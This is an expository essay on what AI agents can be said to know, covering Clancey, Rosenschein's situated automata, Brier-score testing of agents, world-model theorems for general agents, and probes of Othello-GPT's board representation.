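Asking whether the copier "knew" that a page was on the glass can mean several things. In *The Frame of Reference Problem in Cognitive Modeling*, Clancey (1989) separates the designer's categories, the machine's interaction with its surroundings, and an observer's theory of the patterns in its behaviour. In the copier, "the page to be copied" is one of the designer's categories, the interaction is a cover closing and a sensor responding, and "It thinks we're done" is an observer's theory. The frame-of-reference problem is the risk of mistaking one of these for another, and Clancey later raised it against Vera and Simon.

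One of Clancey's examples is AARON, a program by the artist Harold Cohen that drew people standing in gardens. Viewers saw figures and plants arranged in depth. AARON stored very little about objects in general and no internal picture of the drawing it was making. It adjusted each line to the current state of the drawing and followed simple two-dimensional rules, such as finding enough space for the next figure. The viewer supplies the distance between two people in the garden, though it is so obvious in the picture that a tester might search the program for it.

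The researchers Clancey discusses disagree about where a machine's knowledge is. In a classical planner such as STRIPS, it consists of descriptions of the world stored in memory. For Agre, it is the machine's capacity to maintain certain relations with things around it, which is why he described those things in deictic terms. In Cohen's work, an observer attributes it to the machine. Stanley Rosenschein placed it in the designer's specification of how the machine's states should correspond to states of the environment. Clancey thought that the last three approaches improved on the first, but that the programs in all four still contained their designers' categories. Calling a signal "potentially-attacking-bee", for example, doesn't give the program a new way of seeing bees.

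### Knowledge as correlation

Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics*, began from a definition that most researchers took for granted, in which a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence expressing the fact or can derive one from the sentences it stores. By this definition, Shakey knew that box 1 was in room R2 because a sentence to that effect was on its list, and Pengi knows nothing about bees because it stores no sentences. Rosenschein proposed instead to analyse knowledge as a relation between the state of a machine and the state of its environment over time. The analyst would use logic to describe this relation, but the machine itself need not contain any. He called this the situated-automata approach.

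Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, developed the idea into a method of design. Under their definition, a machine knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation in which the machine could be in its present internal state. If $s(w)$ is the machine's internal state in situation $w$, then

$$K\varphi \text{ holds in } w \iff \varphi \text{ holds in every possible } w' \text{ with } s(w') = s(w).$$

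$K\varphi$ means "the machine knows that $\varphi$". Suppose that the copier's handler sensor is on. In some possible situations with the sensor on, the handler holds one page, in others three, and in others two with a third on the floor. The handler has paper in it in all of these situations, so the copier knows that. Pages are missing in some of them, so the copier doesn't know that all the originals are loaded, even when the user has loaded them all.

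This definition satisfies the rules of a standard logic of knowledge called S5. Whatever the machine knows is true, because the actual situation is one of those that match its internal state. If it knows two facts, it also knows whatever follows from them together. It knows which facts it knows and which it doesn't, because its knowledge is the same in every situation that matches its internal state. Rosenschein and Kaelbling got these properties without storing any formulas in the machine. A designer could specify in logic what a robot should know and then, as Clancey describes, compile the specification into a circuit.

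By this definition, Pengi knows something about bees. If one of its signals is on only when a block is in line with a bee, then whenever that signal is on, Pengi knows that a block is in line with a bee. A tester can establish this by moving blocks and watching the signal, without having to find any words inside the program.

### What a thermostat knows

An idealised thermostat has two internal states, heating on and heating off. It turns the heating on when its sensor cools to 19 degrees, turns it off when the sensor warms to 21, and makes no change in between. When the heating is on, the thermostat knows that its sensor is no warmer than 21 degrees. When the heating is off, it knows that the sensor is no cooler than 19. It never knows whether the sensor is below 20, because the heating can be either on or off at both 19.5 and 20.5 degrees. A tester who used only 20 degrees as the threshold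 would wrongly conclude that the thermostat knew nothing about temperature.

People usually want to know about the room, though, and the thermostat responds only to the sensor. A lamp next to the sensor may heat it to 22 degrees while the room is at 15. If we count that situation as possible, the thermostat doesn't know that the room is above 19 degrees, even when it is and there is no lamp. Counting it changes nothing inside the thermostat, so what the thermostat knows depends partly on which situations the analyst considers possible.

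Clancey criticised Rosenschein on similar grounds. Rosenschein's "background constraints", which described how a machine was connected to its environment, were sentences that a designer had written and might later read differently. Clancey inferred that nobody could permanently fix the meaning of such a specification. The lamp example partly supports him, since "the room is warm" seemed a safe description of what the sensor detected until somebody thought of lamps. But a tester who has written down the possible situations and defined the terms can still find out whether the internal state distinguishes those situations. Once that is done, whether the copier's sensor responds to a sheet of paper doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

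By this definition, a brick also has knowledge. If it has only one internal state, it knows every fact that holds in all the possible situations, such as that the house has a heating system, but nothing that varies between them. This is harmless as long as a tester asks about things that vary. If every test puts the key in the chest, an agent that always answers "the key is in the chest" hasn't shown that it can tell where the key is.

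### Knowledge that an agent cannot use

A more serious objection is that, by the definition, machines know things they can't use. Suppose the combination of a safe is always the smaller of the two prime factors of a long number printed on its door. An agent reads and stores the number. In every situation where the agent has that number in memory, the safe has the same combination, so by the definition the agent already knows the combination. But it can't open the safe until it has factored the number, which could take too long to be practical.

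Language-model agents have a milder version of this problem. An agent's context might state which drawer a key started in and then list two hundred moves from drawer to drawer. This information determines where the key is now, so under the definition the agent counts as knowing the key's location as soon as the text is in its context, even if the model can't keep track of two hundred moves.

The objection succeeds if the definition is meant to capture everything we mean by knowledge, because we normally expect people who know something to be able to act on it or answer questions about it. But the definition still gives a tester a useful limit on what information an agent has. If two situations leave the agent in exactly the same internal state, it has no basis for responding to them differently, however the question is worded. When the states differ, the tester still has to find out whether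 the difference affects what the agent says or does.

### What a fair test needs

Suchman borrows an example from the philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and John Searle in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he takes. If the two lists differ, either the shopper took the wrong item or the detective wrote down the wrong one. Suchman argues that we need the shopper's list and a record of the shopping that depends on neither man to find out which. In her copier study, the videotapes were that record.

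A tester of an AI agent needs an independent record for the same reason, such as the variables of a simulator or a copy of the file system taken when the question is asked. The tester can't rely on the agent's report of what it did, because the report may contain the error the tester is looking for. The test script isn't enough either, because it may list the key in drawer 3 when the agent has since knocked it into drawer 4.

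The tester also needs to work out which situations the agent's observations allowed it to tell apart. One way is to list the possible situations and group those that would have produced the same observations. For the copier, every situation with paper in the handler goes into one group. The agent's evidence settles a question only if the answer is the same throughout the group. "Is there paper in the handler?" meets this condition. "Are all the pages loaded?" does not, so the right answer is "can't tell" or a probability, and marking "can't tell" as a failure penalises the agent for not having a better sensor.

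The tester should then ask about those distinctions in a form the agent can use. An agent that searches a chest from left to right may know which drawer comes next without having numbered the drawers. It might fail when asked whether it has opened drawer 3 but answer correctly when someone points at the same drawer. Failing the numbered question shows that the agent can't use the tester's numbering, but it may still know which drawers it has opened.

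Deciding what counts as an observation can be hard. The copier user had an instruction in front of her to load all her originals, but Suchman found no evidence that she had consulted it, and inferred that she thought she already knew what to do. The user may have read the instruction and made her mistake anyway, or she may have lacked the information because she never looked at it. Language-model agents are easier to test because the program around the model can log which text the model received. When that program has cut the record to save space, a tester can score the agent once against everything it was shown and once against what was still in its context. The difference between the scores measures how much the cut hurt the agent's performance.

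### Scoring the four drawers

In the example of the key in the four drawers, once drawers 1 and 2 have turned out to be empty, the belief is 1/2 for each of the other two.

Suppose that one agent is certain that the key is in drawer 3, and another gives 1/2 to each remaining drawer and picks one when it has to guess. Both guess correctly half the time, so a test that counts correct guesses can't separate them. The Brier score, which forecasters use to grade predictions of the weather, can. If $p_i$ is the probability that the agent gives to drawer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the drawer with the key and 0 for the others, the score is

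$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. The certain agent scores 0 if the key is in drawer 3. If the key is in drawer 4, it scores 1 for each of the two drawers, or 2 in total. Its expected score is 1. The other agent is off by 1/2 on both drawers 3 and 4 wherever the key is, so it always scores $1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5$.

Even the best possible answer gets 0.5, because the evidence doesn't settle which drawer it is. We can separate this unavoidable part from the agent's own error. Let $b_i$ be the probability that the evidence supports for drawer $i$. The expected score is then

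$$\sum_i (p_i - b_i)^2 + \sum_i b_i(1 - b_i).$$

The first sum measures how far the agent's answer is from what its evidence supports. The second sum depends only on the evidence, so no agent with the same observations can reduce it. The table also includes an agent that has forgotten its search and one that is certain the object is in a drawer it has already found empty.

| Probabilities for drawers 1 to 4 | Chance of a correct guess | Expected Brier score | Due to missing evidence | Due to the agent's error |
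|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The forgetful agent guesses correctly half as often as the agent that is certain of drawer 3, yet it has the better Brier score. It has lost what it learned, while the certain agent has kept what it learned but has no grounds for its certainty. To distinguish these faults, a tester has to check the individual probabilities as well as accuracy or the Brier score, especially whether the agent still gives any probability to the drawers it found empty.

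Comparing the answer with the evidence also removes luck from the result. When the key is in drawer 3, the agent that was certain of drawer 3 gets a perfect Brier score of 0, and the careful agent gets 0.5. A tester who ran the test once and compared the answers only with the key's actual location would prefer the wrong agent. Averaging over many runs would correct this, but a tester who knows what the evidence supports can see the overconfident agent's error in a single answer.

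Now suppose somebody secretly moves the key to drawer 1 after the agent has searched it. The careful agent still gives 1/2 each to drawers 3 and 4, and its Brier score rises to 1.5. If it had no reason to expect anyone to move the key, its answer was the best its evidence allowed. If its instructions warned that people sometimes put keys back in searched drawers, it should have kept some probability on drawers 1 and 2, and it is partly responsible for the error. The independent record shows the answer was wrong in both cases, but the tester also has to know what the agent was told to assign responsibility for the error.

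If an agent can't report probabilities, a tester can offer it a choice instead. Suppose the agent loses 10 points for opening the wrong drawer but can give up 1 point to find out where the key is. An agent that treats the two remaining drawers as equally likely expects to lose 5 points by guessing, so it should give up the point. An agent that is certain the key is in drawer 3 sees no reason to do so, and loses 5 points on average. The two agents guess equally well, but the tester can tell them apart by their choices.

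Outside such small examples, testers can rarely calculate what the evidence supports. They can estimate it by giving the same observations to several informed people or to a fresh copy of the model. These estimates depend on the judges' assumptions about which situations are possible, so testers should write those assumptions down before they see the agent's answers. Otherwise, once testers learn that the key was in drawer 4, they can easily decide that the agent should have known.

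## Proofs about which agents must contain a world model

An observer who watches Pengi play can't tell whether its rules amount to an implicit model of how blocks slide. An agent that accepts many goals gives the observer more choices to compare. Theorists have recently proved that if such an agent does well enough on enough goals, the observer can work out how the environment behaves from the agent's choices alone.

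### The good regulator theorem

People often cite an older theorem in support of the same conclusion. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published it in 1970 under the title *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that acts to keep a system steady, such as a thermostat.

Conant and Ashby proved a weaker result than the title of their paper, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, suggests. According to Richens, Abel and colleagues in *General agents contain world models* (2025), they proved that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that minimises the entropy of its environment (roughly, how unpredictable it is) must have a deterministic policy, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby then interpreted this mapping from states to actions as a model.

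Suppose a cellar stays at 12 degrees in any weather as long as its door is shut. A regulator that always keeps the door shut does its job perfectly. It would still count as a model, even though nobody could learn anything about the weather from its policy, which is the same in all weather.

### Goals and failure rates

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a stricter definition. They define a world model as an estimate of the environment's transition function with bounded error relative to each true probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$, or $P$ for short.

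The proofs assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the probabilities of moving between states never change, and that some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent sees the whole state at every step and follows a deterministic policy that takes a goal as an input.

The simplest goals are to bring about a certain state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequential goal puts several of these in a fixed order, and its depth $n$ is the number of subgoals. A composite goal offers alternative sequences, and the agent meets it by completing any one of them. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is likely to go wrong, the robot should look for the engineer.

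The failure rate $\delta$ is relative to the best possible policy. If the best policy achieves a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 must achieve it with probability at least 0.6. The same relative bound must hold for every goal up to depth $n$.

### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door 30% of the time, and the door then swings shut. An investigator gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. In the first, it beeps, pushes the door ten times, and the door opens at most $k$ times. In the second, it flashes a light, pushes the door ten times, and the door opens more than $k$ times.

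The robot has to beep or flash before it knows how the pushes will turn out. Whichever it does, it then keeps going back to the door and pushing. So its first action reveals only which outcome it treats as more likely.

The investigator repeats the question with increasing values of $k$. The door opens at most twice with probability 0.38, so when $k$ is 2, a robot with a failure rate of zero flashes its light. The door opens at most three times with probability 0.65, so when $k$ is 3, the robot beeps. The investigator divides 3 by 10 and estimates that the door opens 30% of the time. The estimate is exactly right partly by luck, because the robot would have switched at the same point for any true probability between about 0.26 and 0.35.

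A robot with a higher failure rate can switch at the wrong value of $k$. If $\delta$ is 0.4, the robot may already beep when $k$ is 2, because a 0.38 chance of success is more than 60% of the best available chance, 0.62. The investigator would then estimate 20%.

Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the full set of transition probabilities. The investigator needs only the robot's first action each time, so nobody has to push the door. Unlike researchers who use probes, the investigator doesn't need access to the robot's activations.

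### How accurate the recovered model is

Richens and colleagues prove that for any depth greater than 1, the estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The test needs one subgoal for the first action and two for each attempt, so 25 attempts make a goal of depth 51. If $P$ is 0.5 and the agent's failure rate is zero, the error is at most $\sqrt{0.5/50}$, or 0.1.

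| True probability | Goal depth | Failure rate | Largest possible error | Error as a share of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0 | 0.10 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 501 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 20% |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0 | 0.020 | 199% |
| 0.01 | 501 | 0 | 0.0063 | 63% |
| 0.01 | 19,801 | 0 | 0.0010 | 10% |

Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of what is possible must have learned an accurate model if it does this on deep enough goals.

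When a transition is rare, the error in its estimated probability can be larger than the probability itself. When $P$ is 0.01 and the depth is 51, the largest possible error is about twice $P$. In the test with 25 attempts, an agent makes the same choices for any probability below about 2.7% as it would if the transition were impossible. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents do not need to learn some rare transitions. This is a significant gap if the rare transition is an accident. The gap closes when the agent has a goal it can reach only through the rare transition, since an agent that took the transition to be impossible might fail at that goal.

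### Agents that look one step ahead

The bound is uninformative for goals of depth 1, so Richens and colleagues proved a second theorem about agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Even if such an agent is optimal, its policy gives no bound on any individual transition probability.

If a lamp has two switches that are equally likely to turn it on, pressing either is optimal, whether they work 1% of the time or 99%. An observer who sees the agent press the left switch learns that it is at least as likely to work as the right, but not how likely either is to work. The agent has to know which action is best for each immediate outcome, but it can know this without knowing any probabilities.

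Longer goals reveal more because they let the investigator compare different numbers of occurrences of the same transition over several attempts. The agent then has to know whether two openings in ten attempts are more likely than five, which it can't work out from a ranking of its actions.

### An experiment with simulated agents

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training.

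They used a simpler version of the test, which compares a run of successes with a run of failures. Suppose a door opens 80% of the time. Ten openings in a row have a probability of 0.11, which is less than the 0.20 for one failure but more than the 0.04 for two failures in a row. An agent that prefers one failure to ten openings, and ten openings to two failures, reveals that the probability of ten openings lies between the other two. Taking the midpoint, 1.5 failures, and solving $P^{10} = (1-P)^{1.5}$ gives an estimate of 0.79 for $P$, the probability that the door opens.

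The average errors in the recovered probabilities were as follows.

| Greatest goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The method still worked well for agents that did well on average, which is encouraging because real agents also fail completely at some things.

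However, all of these agents were model-based, meaning that they estimated the transition probabilities from their training and used them to plan. The experiment shows that an investigator can recover an explicit model from an agent's choices, but it doesn't test whether an agent without an explicit model acquires an implicit one.

The errors also stop falling at around depth 100, probably because by then the method has recovered the agent's own model, including its mistakes. Ten thousand steps spread over 100 combinations of state and action give about 100 tries of each. With 100 tries, an estimate of the probability of something that happens 20% of the time is typically off by about 0.03, close to the error that remained.

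Richens and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for this situation. If an agent acts consistently on its own model, asking it the same questions recovers that model, even if the model is wrong. A tester could therefore find out how an agent models its environment, if the agent is consistent enough.

### Randomised agents and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two of the original assumptions. The first is that the agent is deterministic. A randomised agent might respond to the same question by beeping 70% of the time and flashing 30%, so the investigator looks for the value of $k$ at which beeping becomes the more frequent answer.

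This works only if the failure rate is below 1/2. An agent that tosses a fair coin between the two alternatives always succeeds at least half as often as the best policy, and its choices reveal nothing. For $N$ attempts, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{N}} + \frac{2L}{3N} + \frac{1}{N}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

With 25 attempts, a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of zero, the limit is 0.18, compared with 0.10 for a deterministic agent. At a failure rate of 0.4, the limits rise to 0.28 and 0.13.

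The second assumption is that the agent sees the whole state. Cifuentes proves that the result for randomised agents still holds without this assumption, even if every state looks the same. Suppose the robot can't sense anything. If it moves at random, it will eventually push the stiff door as often as the goal requires, because there is no time limit. Random movement is therefore as good as any other strategy once the robot has beeped or flashed. But to choose between beeping and flashing, the robot must know how often the door opens.

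The blindfolded robot knows how its world works but never knows where it is. As Cifuentes points out, it can also achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so, because the goal refers to real openings of the door, which the robot can't see. If the goals referred only to what the robot observes, an optimal robot wouldn't need to know the probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false, since random movement would no longer be optimal.

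Cifuentes also reduces what the agent has to be good at. In the original test with 25 attempts, the composite goal covers every order of successes and failures, about 34 million sequences. Cifuentes shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough for deterministic agents, and that the error shrinks faster as the depth increases. As in the experiment, each goal compares a run of successes with a run of failures.

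### What an agent has to remember

Another set of theorems addresses more directly what an agent knows about its present state. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) defines a test as a sequence of actions and a result the agent might observe. The agent bets on whether the result will occur.

Suppose an agent watches someone put a key in either drawer 1 or drawer 2 and then close both drawers. In either case, the last thing it sees is two closed drawers. The bet is on whether the key will appear when somebody opens drawer 1. Because people sometimes move keys, the probability that it will appear is 0.9 if the agent saw the key go into drawer 1 and 0.1 if it saw the key go into drawer 2.

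An agent whose memory is the same in both cases has to bet the same way in both. It wins half the time on average, while an agent that remembers wins 90% of the time. Nayebi measures this shortfall as a normalised regret, which here is $1 - 0.5/0.9$, or 0.44. In general, if the probability is at least $1/2 + \gamma$ after one history and at most $1/2 - \gamma$ after the other, an agent that merges the two histories has an average regret of at least

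$$\frac{2\gamma}{1+2\gamma}$$

on those bets. An agent with a lower regret must therefore remember something that separates the two cases.

This result covers only the distinctions that the bets depend on. If nobody bets on the drawers, an agent can forget where the key went without any loss. The agent's memory also doesn't have to contain probabilities.

Simple bets don't show how confident an agent is. An agent that gives drawer 1 a probability of 0.6 and another that gives it 0.9 both bet on drawer 1. Nayebi proves that even perfect answers to every such bet can leave the probabilities undetermined. Offering a lottery with a known chance of winning as an alternative to the drawer helps recover them. If the lottery wins 75% of the time, the first agent takes the lottery and the second takes the drawer. With ten lotteries whose chances of winning are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an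 agent that always chooses correctly, the typical error in the recovered probability is at most 0.05.

A related result is relevant to testers who describe the state in their own terms. If two agents do almost perfectly on the same bets and remember nothing the bets don't require, they must sort the histories into the same groups, though each may represent those groups in its own way.

For environments that the agent sees in full, Nayebi also replaces the worst-case failure rate of Richens and colleagues with an average. This is more realistic, but it weakens the guarantee. The upper bound on the average error in the recovered probabilities never falls below the average regret, however deep the goals are. In an environment with 20 states, the average transition probability is 1/20, so guessing zero for everything gives an average error of 0.05. If the average regret is 5% or more, the bound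 therefore guarantees no better accuracy than guessing zero.

### Models that only have to get the values right

Work on value equivalence starts from what an agent needs a model for. In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the total reward that an agent can expect from there on under a given policy. Researchers call a model value-equivalent to the real environment, for a chosen set of policies and value functions, if calculations with the model give the same results as calculations with the real environment. If the model has the rewards right, this means that for each value function $v$ in the set, and each state and action that matters,

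$$\sum_{s'} \hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s') = \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

Suppose a robot takes a corridor that leads to a red room 80% of the time and a blue room 20% of the time, and both rooms have a value of 7. A model with the percentages reversed is badly wrong about where the robot will end up. But the expected value is 7 either way, so the robot loses no value by planning with this model.

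This result is consistent with that of Richens and colleagues, because their agent must be able to pursue any goal, including "reach the red room", which gives the two rooms different values. Each value function adds one equation for each state and action. With 20 possible next states, there are 20 unknown probabilities, which must add up to one. Nineteen more independent equations, from 19 value functions, would determine them exactly, but with fewer, wrong models can usually satisfy all the equations. An agent with a narrow set of tasks can therefore manage with a distorted model, and adding tasks that depend on new distinctions limits how distorted the model can be.

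A large number of goals doesn't guarantee this. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) looks at choices between two actions whose outcomes are points on a plane, where the cost is the squared distance from a goal. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the uncertain outcomes and $g$ the goal. The difference in expected cost is

$$E|X_1-g|^2 - E|X_2-g|^2 = E|X_1|^2 - E|X_2|^2 - 2g\cdot(E X_1 - E X_2).$$

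To choose the better action for any of the infinitely many goals on the plane, the agent needs only three numbers, which are the difference in average squared length and the two coordinates of the difference in average position. It can forget everything else about how the outcomes are distributed. These are one-step choices, so the example is consistent with the theorem about agents that pursue only immediate outcomes.

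### From the theorems to real agents

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. In reinforcement learning, "model-free" usually describes an agent that has no separate part for predicting the next state. The theorem allows such agents, but it shows that if they are competent enough, their policies contain the information that a model would contain.

The theorem also doesn't show that the agent can use this information in other ways. Suppose the robot with the stiff door stores a table that lists "flash" for $k$ from 0 to 2 and "beep" for $k$ from 3 upwards. An investigator can work out from the table that the door opens about 30% of the time, but the robot may be unable to, like the agent that has read the number on the safe and can't factor it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved only that the policy encodes a model, which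 leaves open whether the agent plans with it and what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

A more basic objection is that the proof's goals are nearly questions about probabilities. An agent that can always tell whether a door is more likely to open at most three times or more than three times obviously has information about how often it opens. Many agents that are good at ordinary errands might be bad at these judgments. In partial reply, Richens and colleagues suggest that other sets of tasks would probably also work. This is plausible because ordinary choices can carry the same information. For example, a robot's choices between the stiff door and detours of various lengths also reveal roughly how often it expects the door to open. But these papers don't show that the tasks we give to real agents include enough such choices.

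The assumptions about the environment also exclude many of the cases where a model would be most useful. One assumption is that every state can be reached from every other, which means the agent can undo anything it does. A coding agent that deletes the only copy of a file can't get it back, so an investigator can't ask it to plan for deleting the same file 25 times. Another assumption is that transition probabilities stay fixed, but websites change while agents use them. The method also requires many questions, because the investigator has to ask several about each combination of state, action and next state. The small environment in the experiment has 2,000 of these combinations, and the number grows with the square of the number of states.

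The recovered model also describes how the state changes, not what the agent believes the current state is. In the original theorem, the agent sees the whole state at every step, so it doesn't need to infer it. In the version for hidden states, the agent may never know what the current state is. Only the theorem about memory concerns the current state, and it applies to agents that do well on bets about what they can't currently see.

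### Whether Brooks was wrong

Richens and colleagues contrast their result with Brooks's view that the world is its own best model. If Brooks meant that an agent could become competent at a wide range of long tasks without acquiring any information about how its actions affect the world, the theorem refutes that claim for the environments it covers.

His robot Herbert, however, collected drink cans and didn't accept other goals, so an investigator couldn't have offered it the choices that the proof requires. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that Herbert contained a model of the office, or that it would have collected cans better with one.

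The theorem is also consistent with Brooks's advice to look at the world instead of storing a description of it. Its agents need information about what their actions will do, but they don't need a stored record of where things are, because they observe the current state.

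## Looking for the state inside trained networks

An agent may acquire a stored record of where things are in training, even if it doesn't need one. When the agent is a neural network, researchers can look for this record in its activations. They first did this with networks that only predict the next item in a sequence, and later with networks that choose actions.

### How to train and check a probe

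Suppose a network reads where a key starts and then a list of moves that carry it from drawer to drawer. To test whether the network tracks the key, a researcher runs the network on thousands of such lists and saves its activations after the last move. The program that generated the lists supplies the key's true final location for each one. The researcher then trains a probe to predict the drawer from the saved activations, without changing the network, and tests the probe on new lists.

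The simplest kind of probe is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the activations for each drawer and picks the drawer with the largest sum. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network and can detect more complicated patterns.

A probe might be accurate even if the network doesn't track the key's location. The activations depend on the list of moves, so they carry traces of those moves, and a powerful probe might compute the location from these traces itself. Researchers therefore train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, though its activations still carry traces of the input. If the probe on the trained network is much more accurate, the difference is due to training.

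Even then, the network may not use what the probe finds. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, distinguish information present in a network's activations from information that affects its predictions. A network that only has to count the moves might preserve the key's location as a by-product, and erasing the location would not change the count.

An intervention tests whether the network uses the information a probe finds. The researcher changes the activations partway through the computation so that the probe reads "drawer 3" instead of "drawer 2", then lets the network finish. If the network now predicts that the key will turn up in drawer 3, the altered activations affect its prediction. A large enough change can disrupt any network, so the researcher should work out the expected output beforehand and check for exactly that.

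### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A person needs to know what is currently on the board to tell which moves are legal.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT, with eight layers (successive stages of computation), to continue lists of Othello moves. It received only the names of squares, with no board and no rules, and its training didn't reward winning. After training on 20 million random legal games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without the games that began with one of the four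 possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. A probe that always guessed "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. The table gives the lowest error rate across all layers.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
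| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

On the network with random weights, the nonlinear probe did hardly any better than the linear one, so its extra power can't by itself explain the 1.7%.

Li and colleagues intervened on 1,000 positions, altering the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They had to repeat the change in several layers, because later layers partly restored the original board. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves it included and legal moves it left out as errors. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. On boards that no legal game could produce, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. Such boards never appeared in its training, so the network can't have been reproducing memorized games.

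This is good evidence that the network uses what it stores about each square. The evidence that it represents the board's layout is weaker. Li and colleagues found that the probe's weights for neighbouring squares formed a rough grid, but random weights also produced a jumbled grid. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some of the spatial pattern may therefore come from the probing method, and that nobody has yet shown precisely how the network uses the board's structure.

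### "Mine" and "theirs"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the earlier linear probes had done badly because of how the discs were labelled. Li and colleagues had concluded from those results that the network represented the board in a complicated, nonlinear way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg trained linear probes on the same network to read whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and accuracy rose to 99.6%. Linear probes for black and white never got above 75%, and guessing the most common contents of each square at each point in the game gives 62%.

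A short calculation shows why the labels matter so much. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when $m$ and $t$ are equal. If the activations contain $m$ and $t$ separately, a linear probe can only calculate a sum of the form

$$am + bt + c,$$

which has to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two cases with a black disc give $a+b+c$ and $-a-b+c$, which add up to $2c$, so $c$ must be positive. The two cases with a white disc give $a-b+c$ and $-a+b+c$, which also add up to $2c$, so $c$ must be negative. No choice of weights works. A nonlinear probe can combine $m$ and $t$, and in doing so it translates the network's categories into the researcher's.

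A spectator describes the board in terms of black and white. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and the same rule applies to both, so the useful distinction is whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. "Mine" is a deictic representation like those in Pengi, but Agre and Chapman designed Pengi's, while Othello-GPT's emerged in training. A tester who had only tried linear probes for black and white would have concluded that the network barely represented the board. When a probe fails, the information may be missing, or the tester may have looked for it in the wrong terms. Nanda and colleagues draw the same lesson and warn of "projecting our preconceptions".

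The new labels also made intervention simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding a single list of numbers to the activations in each layer. This left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the change. Removing a disc left 0.02 errors per position.

Two findings limit what we can conclude from the probes' high accuracy. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on an Othello network with only one layer, so reading the board may take less computation than it seems to. Nanda and colleagues also found that in the second half of a game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probe could read the whole board. Interventions on the board still worked at this stage of the game, with 0.11 errors against 1.99. The researchers suggest that the network has several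 ways of finding legal moves, some of which don't need the full board. An intervention can therefore show that a network uses a representation without showing that the network always depends on it.

### Many local rules

Neither study explained how Othello-GPT works out what is on the board. In 2024, interpretability researchers traced some of the calculation to individual neurons. One neuron responds when a player has just played A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It then pushes the activations towards "theirs" for B4, C4 and D4. That label is often right, because the player who has just moved is now the opponent and may have captured that line. When it is wrong, later layers correct it.

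This neuron's rule applies only to those squares, whereas a person who knows Othello would apply the same rule about trapped discs anywhere on the board. The researchers' best guess was that the network calculates the board from many such rules, though they couldn't rule out that it also uses a more general procedure.

The network therefore represents the current state accurately, but may have nothing like a compact world model. The blindfolded robot in Cifuentes's proof is the reverse, since it knows how its door behaves but never knows where it is. Local rules might also fail on unusual boards where the general rule would succeed, and a probe tested on ordinary games wouldn't reveal this.

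### How much of the state a task needs

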